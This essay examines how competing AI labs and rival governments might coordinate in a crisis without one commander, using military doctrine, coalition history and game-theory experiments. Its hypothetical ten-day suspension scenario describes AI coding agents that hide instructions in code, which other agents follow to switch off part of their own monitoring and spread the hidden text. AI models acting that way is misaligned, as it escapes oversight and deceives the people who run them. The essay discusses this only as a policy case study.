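# Unity of effort without unity of command among rival AI labs and governments

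## What do unity of command, unity of effort and shared intent mean?

Unity of command is the military principle that all the forces in an operation answer to one commander, who has the authority to direct them toward a common purpose. Unity of effort is looser. It means that people coordinate toward common objectives, even if they belong to different organisations and take orders from different superiors. Armies usually try to achieve unity of effort by imposing unity of command. Nobody could do that in a crisis caused by advanced AI, because the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models (labs, for short) compete with one another, regulators have power over some labs but not others, and some of the governments behind the regulators are also rivals. It is an open question whether these actors could still act together, under pressure, on a purpose they had agreed beforehand.

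The Vicksburg campaign of the American Civil War is a favourite military example of success without a common commander. In 1863 Major General Ulysses Grant wanted to take Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi, as part of his land campaign. Rear Admiral David Porter, who commanded the Union ships on the river, wanted to open the river to trade. The army and the fleet had separate chains of command, so neither man could give the other orders. Grant needed to cross the river south of Vicksburg, but only the Navy had ships to carry his troops, and the ships were north of the city. The two men agreed on a plan, and the fleet ran past the Vicksburg guns in April and ferried the army across. Grant laid siege, and the garrison surrendered in July. Garrett Chandler, a US Army major who retells the campaign for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls it the "quintessential example"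 of unity of effort without unity of command.

Grant and Porter are also a fairly easy example. They had different superiors but the same president, who could have settled a quarrel between them. They had the same enemy, each needed something the other had, and neither stood to gain if the other failed. Competing labs and rival states have few of those advantages.

### What the doctrine asks of a commander

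American doctrine has long treated a single commander as the normal way to get people working toward the same goal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unified Action Armed Forces (UNAAF)* (2001), since replaced by later editions, states that "unity of command is central to unity of effort". Chandler finds the same claim in Joint Publication 1, the foundation of US joint doctrine, whose current first volume dates from August 2023 according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*. Chandler thinks the emphasis is misplaced. Eight of the US Army's nine principles of war, such as surprise and security, are things to achieve, while unity of command is a means to something else. The Army's manual on staff work also says that unity of command may be unattainable when several agencies or nations take part. Chandler would put unity of effort on the list instead.

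NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) lists twelve principles for joint and multinational operations. Unity of effort comes first and unity of command does not appear, as one might expect of an alliance of sovereign states.

Commander's intent is a superior's short statement of an operation's purpose and the conditions that would count as success. It lets a hierarchy keep working when orders no longer fit events. NATO prescribes no fixed format, but the statement usually has two parts, a purpose and one or more objectives. The purpose matters most, because subordinates can still pursue it when they can't carry out their orders. For example, a captain ordered to hold a bridge so that a convoy can cross before dawn will look for a ford if the bridge has been destroyed. The captain would have no reason to do so if the orders were only to hold the bridge.

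NATO has built a philosophy around this device called mission command, in which superiors decide what to achieve and leave subordinates to work out how. Superiors have to explain the outcome and the reasons for it, provide enough resources and authority, and tolerate mistakes. Subordinates have to accept responsibility and act within the intent. Both must trust each other, and in NATO's account that trust grows out of shared experience and a common culture within the force. These conditions are where the analogy with AI companies is weakest.

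### What happens when no single commander is possible

Soldiers often work beside people they cannot command, such as allied contingents, civilian ministries, aid agencies and private firms. NATO addresses this in one paragraph headed "Unity of command or unity of effort". Where other organisations own the assets and have separate aims, the commander should try to align them through a common purpose. The commander still forms an intent, gives guidance and sets limits, but may have to negotiate these with the other parties instead of imposing them.

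NATO expects that coordination and deconfliction "may be the best that can be achieved" with organisations outside the command structure, and that in many cases only deconfliction may be possible. Deconfliction means exchanging enough information to avoid accidental interference, without pursuing a common aim. For example, an aid convoy and an army column can deconflict by telling each other which road they will use, without agreeing on the purpose of either journey.

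A more demanding option is what the military calls synchronisation. Separate units agree and commit in advance to coordinate their courses of action, so that their efforts coincide at the moment that matters. NATO acknowledges that this takes a lot of staff planning and rehearsal, and that it does not give a commander the greatest possible agility. An advance agreement among labs would probably have the same drawbacks. The more exactly it specified what each party must do, the worse it would fit an unforeseen crisis.

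Even inside NATO, a commander's authority is limited. According to *AJP-01*, the alliance's capstone doctrine, every contingent in a multinational force has two chains of command, one running through the coalition and the other back to the contingent's own government. Governments attach caveats, which restrict what their forces may do inside the coalition and can rule out particular tasks or missions. Commanders therefore have to rely less on formal authority and more on "coordination, communication and consensus". NATO's rule of thumb for dealing with partners is that all have a voice, some have a vote and others have a veto, and that a headquarters should know which partners have which.

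In 2001, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly warned officers not to equate work between government agencies with the command and control of a military operation, because agencies have different and sometimes conflicting goals, procedures and ways of making decisions. American disaster responders have gone further by using Unified Command, a joint body that sets one list of objectives while each member keeps its own authority.

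In most of this doctrine, a commander with a staff and a mission still drafts an intent first and then persuades others to support it. No one has that standing among competing labs and rival governments. They would need shared intent, meaning a purpose, an end state and a set of limits agreed by actors who do not answer to one another. Shared intent takes only its name and content from the military idea. It lacks the commander's authority and several other things that a hierarchy provides so routinely that its members rarely think about them.

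### What a hierarchy supplies without anyone noticing

Shared intent first requires someone with the authority to set it. A NATO commander's authority comes from governments, which transfer forces to the alliance under conditions of function, time and place. Each commander then delegates part of that authority, and NATO holds that nobody can delegate more than they received. A lieutenant may think the intent foolish but does not question the commander's right to set it. Labs would question that right because they have no common superior, and they would see an intent drafted by one of them as a competitor's proposal. A regulator can provide the authority for companies in its jurisdiction, but no regulator has jurisdiction over all of them, and no state accepts that another may define its purposes.

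Someone also has to settle disputes. Chandler describes two neighbouring battalions whose shared boundary is also the boundary between two corps, or even two field armies. They may receive quite different guidance from above, but they probably share a commander at some level, who can settle a disagreement that matters enough. NATO's governments have no such person. Their political body, the North Atlantic Council, decides by consensus, which NATO describes as "unanimity and common accord". Labs could take a contract dispute to court, but a court would be unlikely to rule on the facts of an AI incident within days, and there is no judge whom both an American lab and a Chinese ministry must obey. In a crisis, they would likely face awkward disputes about whether the danger is real, whether everyone has stopped, and when they may start again.

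Sanctions are a mixed case, because coalitions manage with less central punishment than one might think. Personnel whom a country sends to NATO remain under its full command, including for discipline. A coalition commander with a disobedient foreign officer therefore depends on the officer's own government, which has the power to punish him. If a lab breaks its word to other labs, they can complain, stop cooperating or tell the press. A regulator may be able to fine the lab if it operates in the regulator's jurisdiction and has broken a law as well as a promise. States can do little to each other except retaliate, which in the middle of a crisis may do more damage than the original breach.

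A hierarchy also gathers information, because subordinates must report to a headquarters, which combines their reports into one picture. NATO wants friendly forces to know each other's locations, intentions, freedoms and constraints. The equivalent in the AI industry would be knowing what each lab has trained, what it plans to do next, and what its computing capacity and contracts permit. Companies guard these facts as trade secrets, and their lawyers may worry that sharing them would raise competition law problems. Governments treat the same facts about foreign labs as intelligence targets. Those with the most reason to want a common picture therefore also have good reasons to withhold their part of it.

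The last element is a common stake in the result. Two regiments on the same front may compete for supplies and glory, but neither is better off if the enemy breaks through the other. Coalition members have a weaker common stake, and NATO tells commanders to expect political will to fluctuate, with governments adding caveats or cancelling deployments during a mission. The labs' stakes are even more divided. All would lose from a catastrophe, and all could lose customers and freedom of action after a serious accident at any one of them. Yet each would also gain if its rivals stopped work while it carried on, whereas Porter had no comparable reason to hope that Grant's army would stay idle.

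Each of these five things exists to some degree in the AI world. Each government supplies some of them at home, and a few large firms have leverage over others through contracts, but no single body supplies all five to everyone. Whether governments should put a single authority in charge is a separate question.

### A ten-day suspension

Suppose Lab A, an American company, finds a fault in the AI agents that write much of its internal software. Occasionally, an agent hides instructions in its code. Other agents read the code, follow the instructions, switch off part of their own monitoring and copy the hidden text into their work. Lab A's engineers reproduce a weaker form of the behaviour in an older model that Lab E, a Chinese company, has published for anyone to download. They also see traces of it in the products of two American rivals. Existing filters catch the weaker form but miss what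 the newest, unreleased models write, and Lab A cannot test other companies' unreleased models.

The labs all use and contribute to the same open-source software, so a lab that cleans up alone will pick up the fault again with the next update. Lab A's engineers estimate that if for ten days all five leading labs stopped letting their newest models write code unsupervised, staff could search the shared software and remove the hidden text. If only four stopped, the fifth lab's models would keep putting it back.

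Nine actors matter, and each has a different view of the problem. The legal powers below are assumptions that keep the case simple.

| Actor | What it knows | What it controls | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A (US) | The fault in detail, but only in its own newest models | Its own agents, and the timing of the warning | Ten days of research, its reputation, and any secrets that a full explanation reveals |
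| Lab B (US) | Nothing yet; it has not looked | Its own agents | The launch of a model due in two weeks |
| Lab C (US) | That its agents have behaved oddly, for reasons it cannot explain | Its own agents | Its chance to catch up, since it is behind the others |
| Lab D (US) | Nothing yet; it has few staff who could check | Its own agents, on rented machines | Ten days of research, and the confidence of its investors |
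| Lab E (China) | That its older model shows the weak form | Its own agents, subject to the ministry's orders | Ground to American rivals, and the ministry's trust if it seems to obey them |
| Cloud provider | How much computing Labs B and D use, but not what for | The machines that Labs B and D rent | Revenue, and a lawsuit if it cuts off a customer without grounds |
| US agency | What Lab A reports to it | Strong influence over the four American labs, but no clear power to halt internal use; none over Lab E | The American lead over China, and its standing if it ignores a true warning |
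| EU AI Office | What labs file about the models they sell in Europe | Demands for documents, and fines, on a timetable longer than ten days | The safety of European users, and its credibility |
| Chinese ministry | Lab E's account, and its own suspicion of American motives | Lab E, which it can order to stop | Ground to the United States if the warning is a trick |

Deconfliction would not be enough here. If the labs only told one another which software they were repairing and when, they would avoid some wasted work, but the lab that carried on would still undo the repairs. This case is deliberately hard, and many real incidents would need less coordination. A warning from one security team to another might deal with them.

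A shared intent for this case could fit on half a page. Its purpose might be to stop the fault from passing between the labs' systems. The end state could be that every lab has searched its own code, the common software is clean, and each lab has shown this to someone the others accept. The limits might be that nobody has to hand over a model or discuss prices and product plans, that public services keep running, and that the suspension lapses after ten days unless all parties renew it. Each party could add caveats if it declared them early. NATO calls early notice of caveats "imperative" because they can change how a commander decides to carry out a mission.

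Now suppose that on the fourth day Lab C discovers that the fault also spreads through the programs it uses to test new models, which the suspension does not cover. If the labs had agreed only on a rule about writing code, Lab C could keep its test programs running and still comply. Because they agreed on a purpose, it knows that it ought to stop those programs too and tell the others. But stopping them would be a bigger sacrifice than Lab C expected when it made the agreement, no one can order it to stop them, and it cannot see whether Lab B has stopped anything at all.

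## When is it rational to follow a shared plan that nobody can enforce?

A lab might break a shared plan because it doubts that the others will keep to it, or because it would gain by breaking the plan even if they did. Reassurance helps only in the first case. Game theorists model the first case as a stag hunt and the second as a prisoner's dilemma. The ten-day suspension could be either, depending on how much a lab gains by carrying on alone.

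### Doubt and temptation

In a simplified case with two labs, A and B, each must decide whether to pause or continue without seeing what the other does. Each outcome has a score that combines safety and business. If both pause, they get rid of the fault and score 4 each. If both continue, the fault stays but neither falls behind, and they score 2 each. If only one pauses, it loses ten days for no benefit and scores 0, while its rival gets ahead, keeps the fault and scores 3.

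| Scores for Lab A, Lab B | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story that *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) traces to Rousseau. In the story, each of two hunters can catch a hare alone. A stag is worth much more, but catching it takes both of them.

The game has two Nash equilibria in which the labs make definite choices: both pause, or both continue. In a Nash equilibrium, neither lab would gain by changing its own choice alone. Both labs prefer to pause together, but what they do depends on what they expect of each other. If Lab A thinks Lab B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p on average and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is therefore better only if p is above 2/3. A lab with no idea what its rival will do might put p at 1/2,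 and it should then continue. If both labs reason this way, both will continue even though they would prefer to pause together.

Five labs need more trust than two, because any one of them can bring the fault back by continuing. Pausing now is the better choice for a lab only if the chance that all four others pause is above 2/3. If the four decide independently, each must be a little over 90% reliable, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. If each is 80% reliable, the chance that all four pause is only 41%. If the four would all follow the same public signal, they would tend to pause or continue together, and pausing could be the better choice even if each were much less than 90% reliable.

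If the lone continuer's score rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because ten days' lead would win it a market, continuing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. That is more than the 4p from pausing for every possible p. Even a lab that is certain its rival will pause does better by continuing, with 5 instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs continue and score 2 although both would have scored 4 by pausing. The trust required rises gradually with the lone continuer's score. If that score is t, pausing is better only when p is above 2/(6 − t), so the required trust is 67% at a score of 3, 80% at 3.5 and 100% at 4. Above 4, no degree of trust is enough, but a penalty might be. If fines or lost contracts took 2 points off the score for continuing alone, the 5 would become a 3 and the game would be a stag hunt again.

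Researchers use different games to model AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms build-ups between states both ways, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out. A suspension is a safe practice adopted in the middle of a race, so it probably has features of both games. The labs may also be playing different games from one another. Lab C is behind the others and might score 5 by carrying on alone, while each of the other four would score 3 by doing so. One lab like C is enough to make the plan fail, because the other four can work out that it will continue and that they would score nothing by pausing. The plan therefore depends on how tempted the most tempted lab is, not on the average temptation.

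### Rivals who can watch each other

The table assumes that each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Real labs can react to one another, and the prospect of a reaction might restrain them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete stop to an all-out race. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does.

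In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety advances at a fraction g of racing speed. A single hazard rate represents the danger of racing. If this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that both firms get from racing outweighs the danger, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these values both are equilibria, so two firms that would prefer to pace can be stuck in a race. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. The loss is small, but a firm that only maximises profit would still race to avoid it.

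In the middle range, each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race permanently if it sees the other stop. The threat weakens if firms can hide their progress. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where firms can keep new capabilities secret for a fixed time before release, pacing in the middle range is possible only if that delay is short enough. This is a difficulty for the ten-day suspension, which covers unreleased models that no outsider can see. If the hazard is high enough, pacing is possible however long the delay, but whenever progress is hidden, racing is also an equilibrium.

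### Why more messages may not remove the doubt

Even if doubt is the only problem, it is hard to resolve by talking, as computer scientists have known since the 1970s from a puzzle called the coordinated attack problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a version in which two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn but will not move without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends a confirmation. B knows that A is waiting for it, so B will not move without knowing that the confirmation arrived. A must then confirm the confirmation, and so on.

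No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan did, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message has to attack without knowing whether it arrives. Since the plan guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary and a shorter plan would work, which contradicts the assumption that this plan was the shortest. The only plan left has no messages, and under that plan B never hears of the attack.

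The generals lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds one layer of this knowledge, but no finite number of layers is enough. Halpern and Moses proved that when messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge without any messages. The same holds if every message arrives eventually but nobody can put a limit on how long it takes.

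This conclusion may seem too strong, since people coordinate every day. Morris and Shin (1996) argue in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that the generals' mistake is to insist on certainty. They suppose that only General A knows whether the enemy is unprepared, and that each message has a small chance of getting lost. If both generals simply follow orders, good orders are easy to write: A attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and B attacks after receiving a single message. The plan goes wrong only if that message is lost.

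The difficulty comes back when each general decides for himself. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that two players may be unable to coordinate even after many messages have arrived safely. Morris and Shin also illustrate this with generals. A lone attack is a disaster for the general who makes it, and a prepared enemy is more likely than a lost message. If B hears nothing, he concludes that the enemy is probably prepared and does not attack. Suppose A knows the enemy is unprepared, sends a message and gets no reply. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, because the reply could only be lost if the message had arrived. With a 1% failure rate, the chance that the message was lost, given that A got no reply, is 50.25%. A therefore thinks that B has probably heard nothing and will not attack, so A does not attack either. B reasons the same way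 about A after receiving one message, as A does about B after receiving one reply, and so on, so the attack never happens however many confirmations arrive.

I know of no closer theoretical counterpart to the difference between command and shared intent.

 

Over the same slightly unreliable line, generals under orders succeed almost every time, while generals who each use their own judgement may never move.

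### What real communication changes

Labs have telephones and video calls, and they do not need to act at exactly the same moment, because two labs that pause within an hour of each other lose little. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that suit actions which only have to happen within a set interval. Ordinary networks can achieve these if messages reliably arrive within a known time. A shared clock also helps. If everybody knows that a time-stamped warning always arrives within an hour, then an hour after the warning is sent, it is common knowledge that someone sent it.

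Morris and Shin offer common p-belief as another substitute for common knowledge. If p is 95%, for example, everyone thinks a fact is at least 95% likely, thinks it at least 95% likely that everyone else thinks so, and so on. Players who have a limited number of options and could coordinate with common knowledge can almost always coordinate with common p-belief, if p is close enough to 100%.

It also matters whether people hear the news together. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle in which two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He then asks whether either can prove that she is muddy, and both say no. Each now realises that if her own forehead had been clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes, so when he asks again, both say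 yes. If he had told each child privately, both would have kept saying no however many times he asked. A warning given to all five labs on one call could likewise achieve more than the same warning given in five separate calls.

Later work on the electronic mail game supports the same conclusion. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players on equal terms, and the players can then coordinate if messages are reliable enough. Morris (2000) found in *Faulty Communication* that the original difficulty in coordinating persists when more than two players hold public meetings but never all meet together. A chain of bilateral calls is therefore a poor substitute for one meeting that everyone attends.

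A lab still can't tell from any of this whether a promise is sincere. In the stag hunt above, Lab B does better if Lab A pauses, whether Lab B itself pauses (4 instead of 0) or continues (3 instead of 2). Lab B therefore has a reason to promise a pause either way, so a strictly logical Lab A would learn nothing from the promise. Good communication can make it common knowledge that all five labs have promised to pause, but that doesn't show that they have paused.

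### Focal points

People can sometimes coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place or time, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such conspicuous answers focal points. They work because each person expects the others to find the same answer conspicuous. An agreement made before a crisis could serve as a focal point even if it bound nobody. A lab that could not reach its rivals, or whose lawyers had told it not to try, could at least make a good guess about what they were doing.

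A focal point solves only part of the problem. It helps people choose between outcomes they would all accept, but it does not remove the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. It also depends on a shared background, and an American lab and a Chinese ministry may not find the same things obvious.

Morris and Shin describe a more worrying limit, at least for shared intent. In their model, people want to act as much like one another as possible, but the best common action depends on circumstances and can fall anywhere on a continuous range. The group can always settle on the best action if the circumstances are common knowledge. But with only common p-belief, however close p is to 1, the only equilibrium is a fixed convention in which everyone does the same thing whatever the circumstances. The result is abstract, and real labs have fewer options, but the point of stating an intent is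 to let people adapt to events, which this group cannot do. Labs may find it much easier to coordinate on "stop for ten days" than on "stop whatever spreads the fault".

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms always know how far they are ahead of safety. Real labs don't know this, and experiments suggest that this kind of ignorance can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

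*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for a common pool at 10 cents each, and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member 5 cents, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost money. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, knowing that neither was binding. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Some groups also knew that the loss would be €15 per member, while others knew only that it would be between €10 and €20.

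A known threshold gives everyone a reason to contribute if the others do. When all ten students give 15 chips, each ends up with €32.50, including a €20 reserve that nobody could spend on chips. A student who gives nothing while the other nine give 15 leaves the group below the threshold and ends up with €22.75. When the threshold is uncertain, buying another of the expensive chips costs €1 and lowers each student's chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents. Each student also receives 5 cents for every chip contributed, so the buyer gains 20 cents from a chip that is worth €2 to the group.

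The students behaved much as these calculations suggest. With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. With an uncertain threshold, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it. The average pool was under 80 chips, compared with over 150 when the threshold was known, although the average pledge was slightly higher.

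In each of the two groups that knew the threshold and failed, one student gave far less than promised and ruined the result for the other nine. About 99% of the 200 students who knew the threshold were reliable enough. If ten people are each 99% reliable, all ten will come through about 90% of the time, which was the groups' success rate.

We can use the same calculation to predict how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of R chips, each extra chip lowers the risk by 1/R. A player then gains from buying an expensive chip only if 15/R + 0.05 is greater than 1, so R must be below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five versions of the game with ten groups in each.

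| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. The results in the top and bottom rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and are not a second confirmation. The last column also qualifies the argument that promises reveal nothing. Every student had a reason to encourage the others with a generous pledge, yet nearly all kept their word when the threshold was known. Barrett writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

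Later experiments found a similar but less dramatic pattern. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), groups of six played over ten rounds, so members could see who was keeping their pledges. Ninety per cent of groups reached $120 when they knew that was the threshold, but 30% did when the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240. When a warning halfway through narrowed that range to $108–$132, 70% did, but with ten groups in each condition this improvement could be chance.

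*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a later experiment by the same researchers, with 750 adults recruited online. When groups had to give up half their money, all succeeded with a known threshold and 80% reached the same sum with an uncertain one. When they had to give up three-quarters, the figures were 64% and 28%. Knowing the threshold helped, but it was not enough when the sacrifice was large. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was higher than they had thought. They then contributed more, but no more than 36% reached the new level. Labs that discovered on the fifth day that they needed twenty days instead of ten might have the same trouble.

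### From students to firms and states

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies threshold experiments to AI companies and argues that they should file their response plans in advance. Mengesha attributes the collapse of cooperation to doubt about what others will do, and suggests that uncertainty about the consequences has the same effect as uncertainty about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg's results don't support either point very well. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, and when the threshold was uncertain, buying another expensive chip was not worth the money even for a student who knew what everyone else would do. Seeing each other's plans would help labs that doubt each other, but it would not be enough for labs that gain by defecting.

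This suggests that labs planning the suspension don't need to agree exactly how much damage the fault could do, as long as they agree on what it would take to remove it. That requirement should be a known threshold, such as "all five labs, for ten days", because a vague one like "most labs, for a few weeks" would tempt each lab to do a little less. But the students all knew the possible range of losses, and every loss in it was worth avoiding, so the result may not apply to a lab that thinks the fault is harmless.

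There are several reasons to expect labs to do worse than the students. The students all had the same money and faced the same loss, but labs' circumstances differ, since one may be about to launch a model while another is short of staff. No student gained from another's loss, but a lab might gain from a rival's. The experimenters counted the chips and showed everyone the totals, but nobody can yet measure what a rival lab's unreleased models are doing.

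Other differences favour the labs. The students were anonymous and in most of these experiments played for real only once, with no reputation to protect and no way to punish a cheat. Labs have to keep dealing with one another, with their regulators and with their own staff, who may reveal cheating. Firms and states also decide through boards, lawyers and ministries, and the effect of this is less clear. These bodies may keep a promise more steadily than a student would, but they may also take longer to decide whether to make one.

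Hurlstone and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to match the numbers in such games to real negotiations, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the percentages. The behavior of real states gives it some support. In 2009, governments endorsed a limit of 2°C on global warming and then pledged cuts that Barrett and Dannenberg considered almost certain to miss it. But governments had many other reasons to pledge too little, including the cost of the cuts and the objections of their own voters.

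## How have allied armies fought together without one commander?

Allied governments have a lot of practice at following shared plans that nobody can enforce. Some coalitions have held together under great strain, but in others a single order showed the limits of the commander's authority.

### Who keeps which powers

A government always keeps full command of its own contingent and lends the coalition's commander only part of its authority. *Command and Control in Coalition Operations*, by the Canadian colonel Davis, describes the two most important grades of this lesser authority. Operational command lets the coalition commander give a contingent new missions and break it up. Operational control lets the commander direct the contingent only as a whole and only toward specific missions, usually within a set time and place. Governments normally grant operational control, and they tend to stick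 to their first decision. Davis cites a survey of NATO armies in central Europe that found no case of a government changing the grant during a peace support mission.

The US Army's manual *The Army in Multinational Operations* (2024) describes three basic structures, which coalitions can combine.

| Structure | Who directs operations | What each government keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | One commander, with a staff from all the member countries | Full command of its own troops, and the right to attach caveats | NATO's permanent headquarters |
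| Lead nation | A commander and most of the staff from one country, usually the one with the most troops | The same, and its contingent usually stays together under its own officers | NATO's force in Afghanistan, under US leadership |
| Parallel | Nobody; national commanders coordinate with one another | Everything it has not chosen to lend | The American and Saudi commands in the Gulf War |

The manual advises against the parallel structure because it has no single commander, and prefers a lead nation where possible. Six Western countries set out the requirements for a lead nation in the Multinational Interoperability Council's *The Lead Nation Concept in Coalition Operations* (2000). A large force helps, but above all the country must be politically acceptable to its partners. Even among these six, France wanted the definition to allow for a group of lead nations. AI companies would probably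 find it harder to agree on a leader, since the lab with the most to contribute is likely to be the one the others are trying to overtake.

An integrated structure can fail too. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, they placed French forces under British command on the NATO model. According to Davis, the French general André Beaufre was furious when the British gave orders directly to French units, and he could not act on instructions from his own government. Beaufre concluded that the model does not work where political difficulties are likely.

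### The Western Front, 1918

Britain and France fought for more than three and a half years of the First World War without a common commander. On 21 March 1918, a German offensive broke through the British line in Picardy and threatened to separate the two armies. If they were separated, the British would want to fall back toward the Channel ports and the French toward Paris. On 26 March, the allies' leaders met at Doullens and chose the French general Ferdinand Foch to keep the two armies together.

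Foch received very little power. According to the text in Chemins de mémoire's *21 mars 1918*, the British and French governments made him responsible for coordinating their armies on the Western Front in agreement with the two commanders-in-chief, and asked both commanders to give him all the information he needed. He could propose and persuade, but nothing in the text allowed him to give orders. He did have a clear purpose, as the allies' first priority was to save Amiens, an important railway junction (Roads to the Great War, 2018). An account in *Diaries*, from the papers of the Australian war historian Charles Bean, says that troops Foch moved up that same day saved Amiens "by a margin of hours". That account introduces a memorandum by Lord Milner, the British minister who had helped arrange Foch's appointment, so it may overstate the appointment's effects. The Germans were also tired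 and short of supplies.

On 3 April, at Beauvais, the governments went further, and the United States joined them. Under the agreement, reproduced in *Ferdinand Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander, 3 April 1918*, Foch was still to coordinate the armies, but he now had "all the powers necessary" to do so, along with the strategic direction of operations. The British, French and American commanders kept full tactical direction of their own armies, and each could appeal to his government if he thought Foch's instructions put his army in danger. On 14 April, Foch became commander-in-chief of the Allied armies in France.

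The right of appeal probably made the larger grant of power possible. Each government that signed was trusting an army it could not replace to a general who was foreign, or who at least answered to several governments, and the right of appeal limited that risk. The right was fairly narrow, since only a commander-in-chief could use it, and only because of danger to his army, not because he disliked Foch's plan.

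The clause also had drawbacks. Each commander judged for himself whether his army was in danger. The agreement set no deadline for an appeal and did not specify whether the commander had to obey in the meantime. An appeal was also most likely when the common plan required one army to take a large risk for the others, which was when Foch most needed obedience. He therefore had to keep persuading commanders he had formal authority to direct.

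According to Davis, Anthony Rice treats the Beauvais agreement as evidence that coalitions need unity of command. Davis thinks it supports unity of effort instead, because Foch mainly coordinated. Davis seems closer to the truth, since a general whose subordinates can appeal his orders to three governments does not have unity of command in the usual sense. But Beauvais went further than an agreement among equals to pursue the same goal, because it gave Foch the job of deciding each week what that goal required. A written statement of intent cannot make those decisions.

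A lab might accept stricter terms for the ten-day suspension if they included a similar clause, perhaps with a right of appeal if stopping its models would interrupt a hospital or a power grid. But a British general who appealed in 1918 would have had to convince a government that also wanted to win the war, whereas a lab that appealed to its own board would find it more sympathetic.

### The Gulf War, 1990 to 1991

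Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and by the time the coalition attacked on the ground it had nearly 700,000 soldiers from 28 countries. According to *The Offensive Takes Shape*, a chapter of the US Army's history of the war, a single ground command that included the Arab troops was virtually impossible for political reasons, so two commands developed instead. The American general Norman Schwarzkopf led the Western forces, and the Saudi prince Khalid bin Sultan led the Arab ones.

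The agreement that let American troops into Saudi Arabia gave the Saudi military "strategic direction" over them. The same phrase had given Foch real power at Beauvais, but in 1990 nobody defined it, according to the Department of Defense's *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992). US Central Command, Schwarzkopf's headquarters, looked up precedents and decided that it meant general guidance without authority to command, because the US Constitution has no provision for foreign command of American troops. The Saudis could still claim authority over the foreign soldiers on their soil. This vagueness helped both governments sign, but it would have been little use for settling a serious dispute.

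The two commands met in the Coalition Coordination, Communication and Integration Center, or C3IC. An American and a Saudi major general set it up in mid-August with a small team, which took a while to work out its role. The center could not give orders to either side. Its middle-ranking officers got intelligence and news of operations from contacts in their own national headquarters. Saudi and American counterparts then turned this into briefings that an officer from either country could deliver. They also dealt with practical matters, such as where units could train and what support Saudi Arabia would provide to the visiting forces.

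According to the Department of Defense, a friendly atmosphere helped, but the centre also depended on formal, predictable meetings, which reduced the risk of surprises and embarrassment. Very senior officers attended, so people took the work seriously. Schwarzkopf, Khalid and the British and French commanders met every day and could take up disagreements that the staff could not settle. The US military still builds such centres. CENTCOM's *CMCC Grows with Representatives from 50 Nations and International Organizations* (2025) describes one for aid to Gaza.

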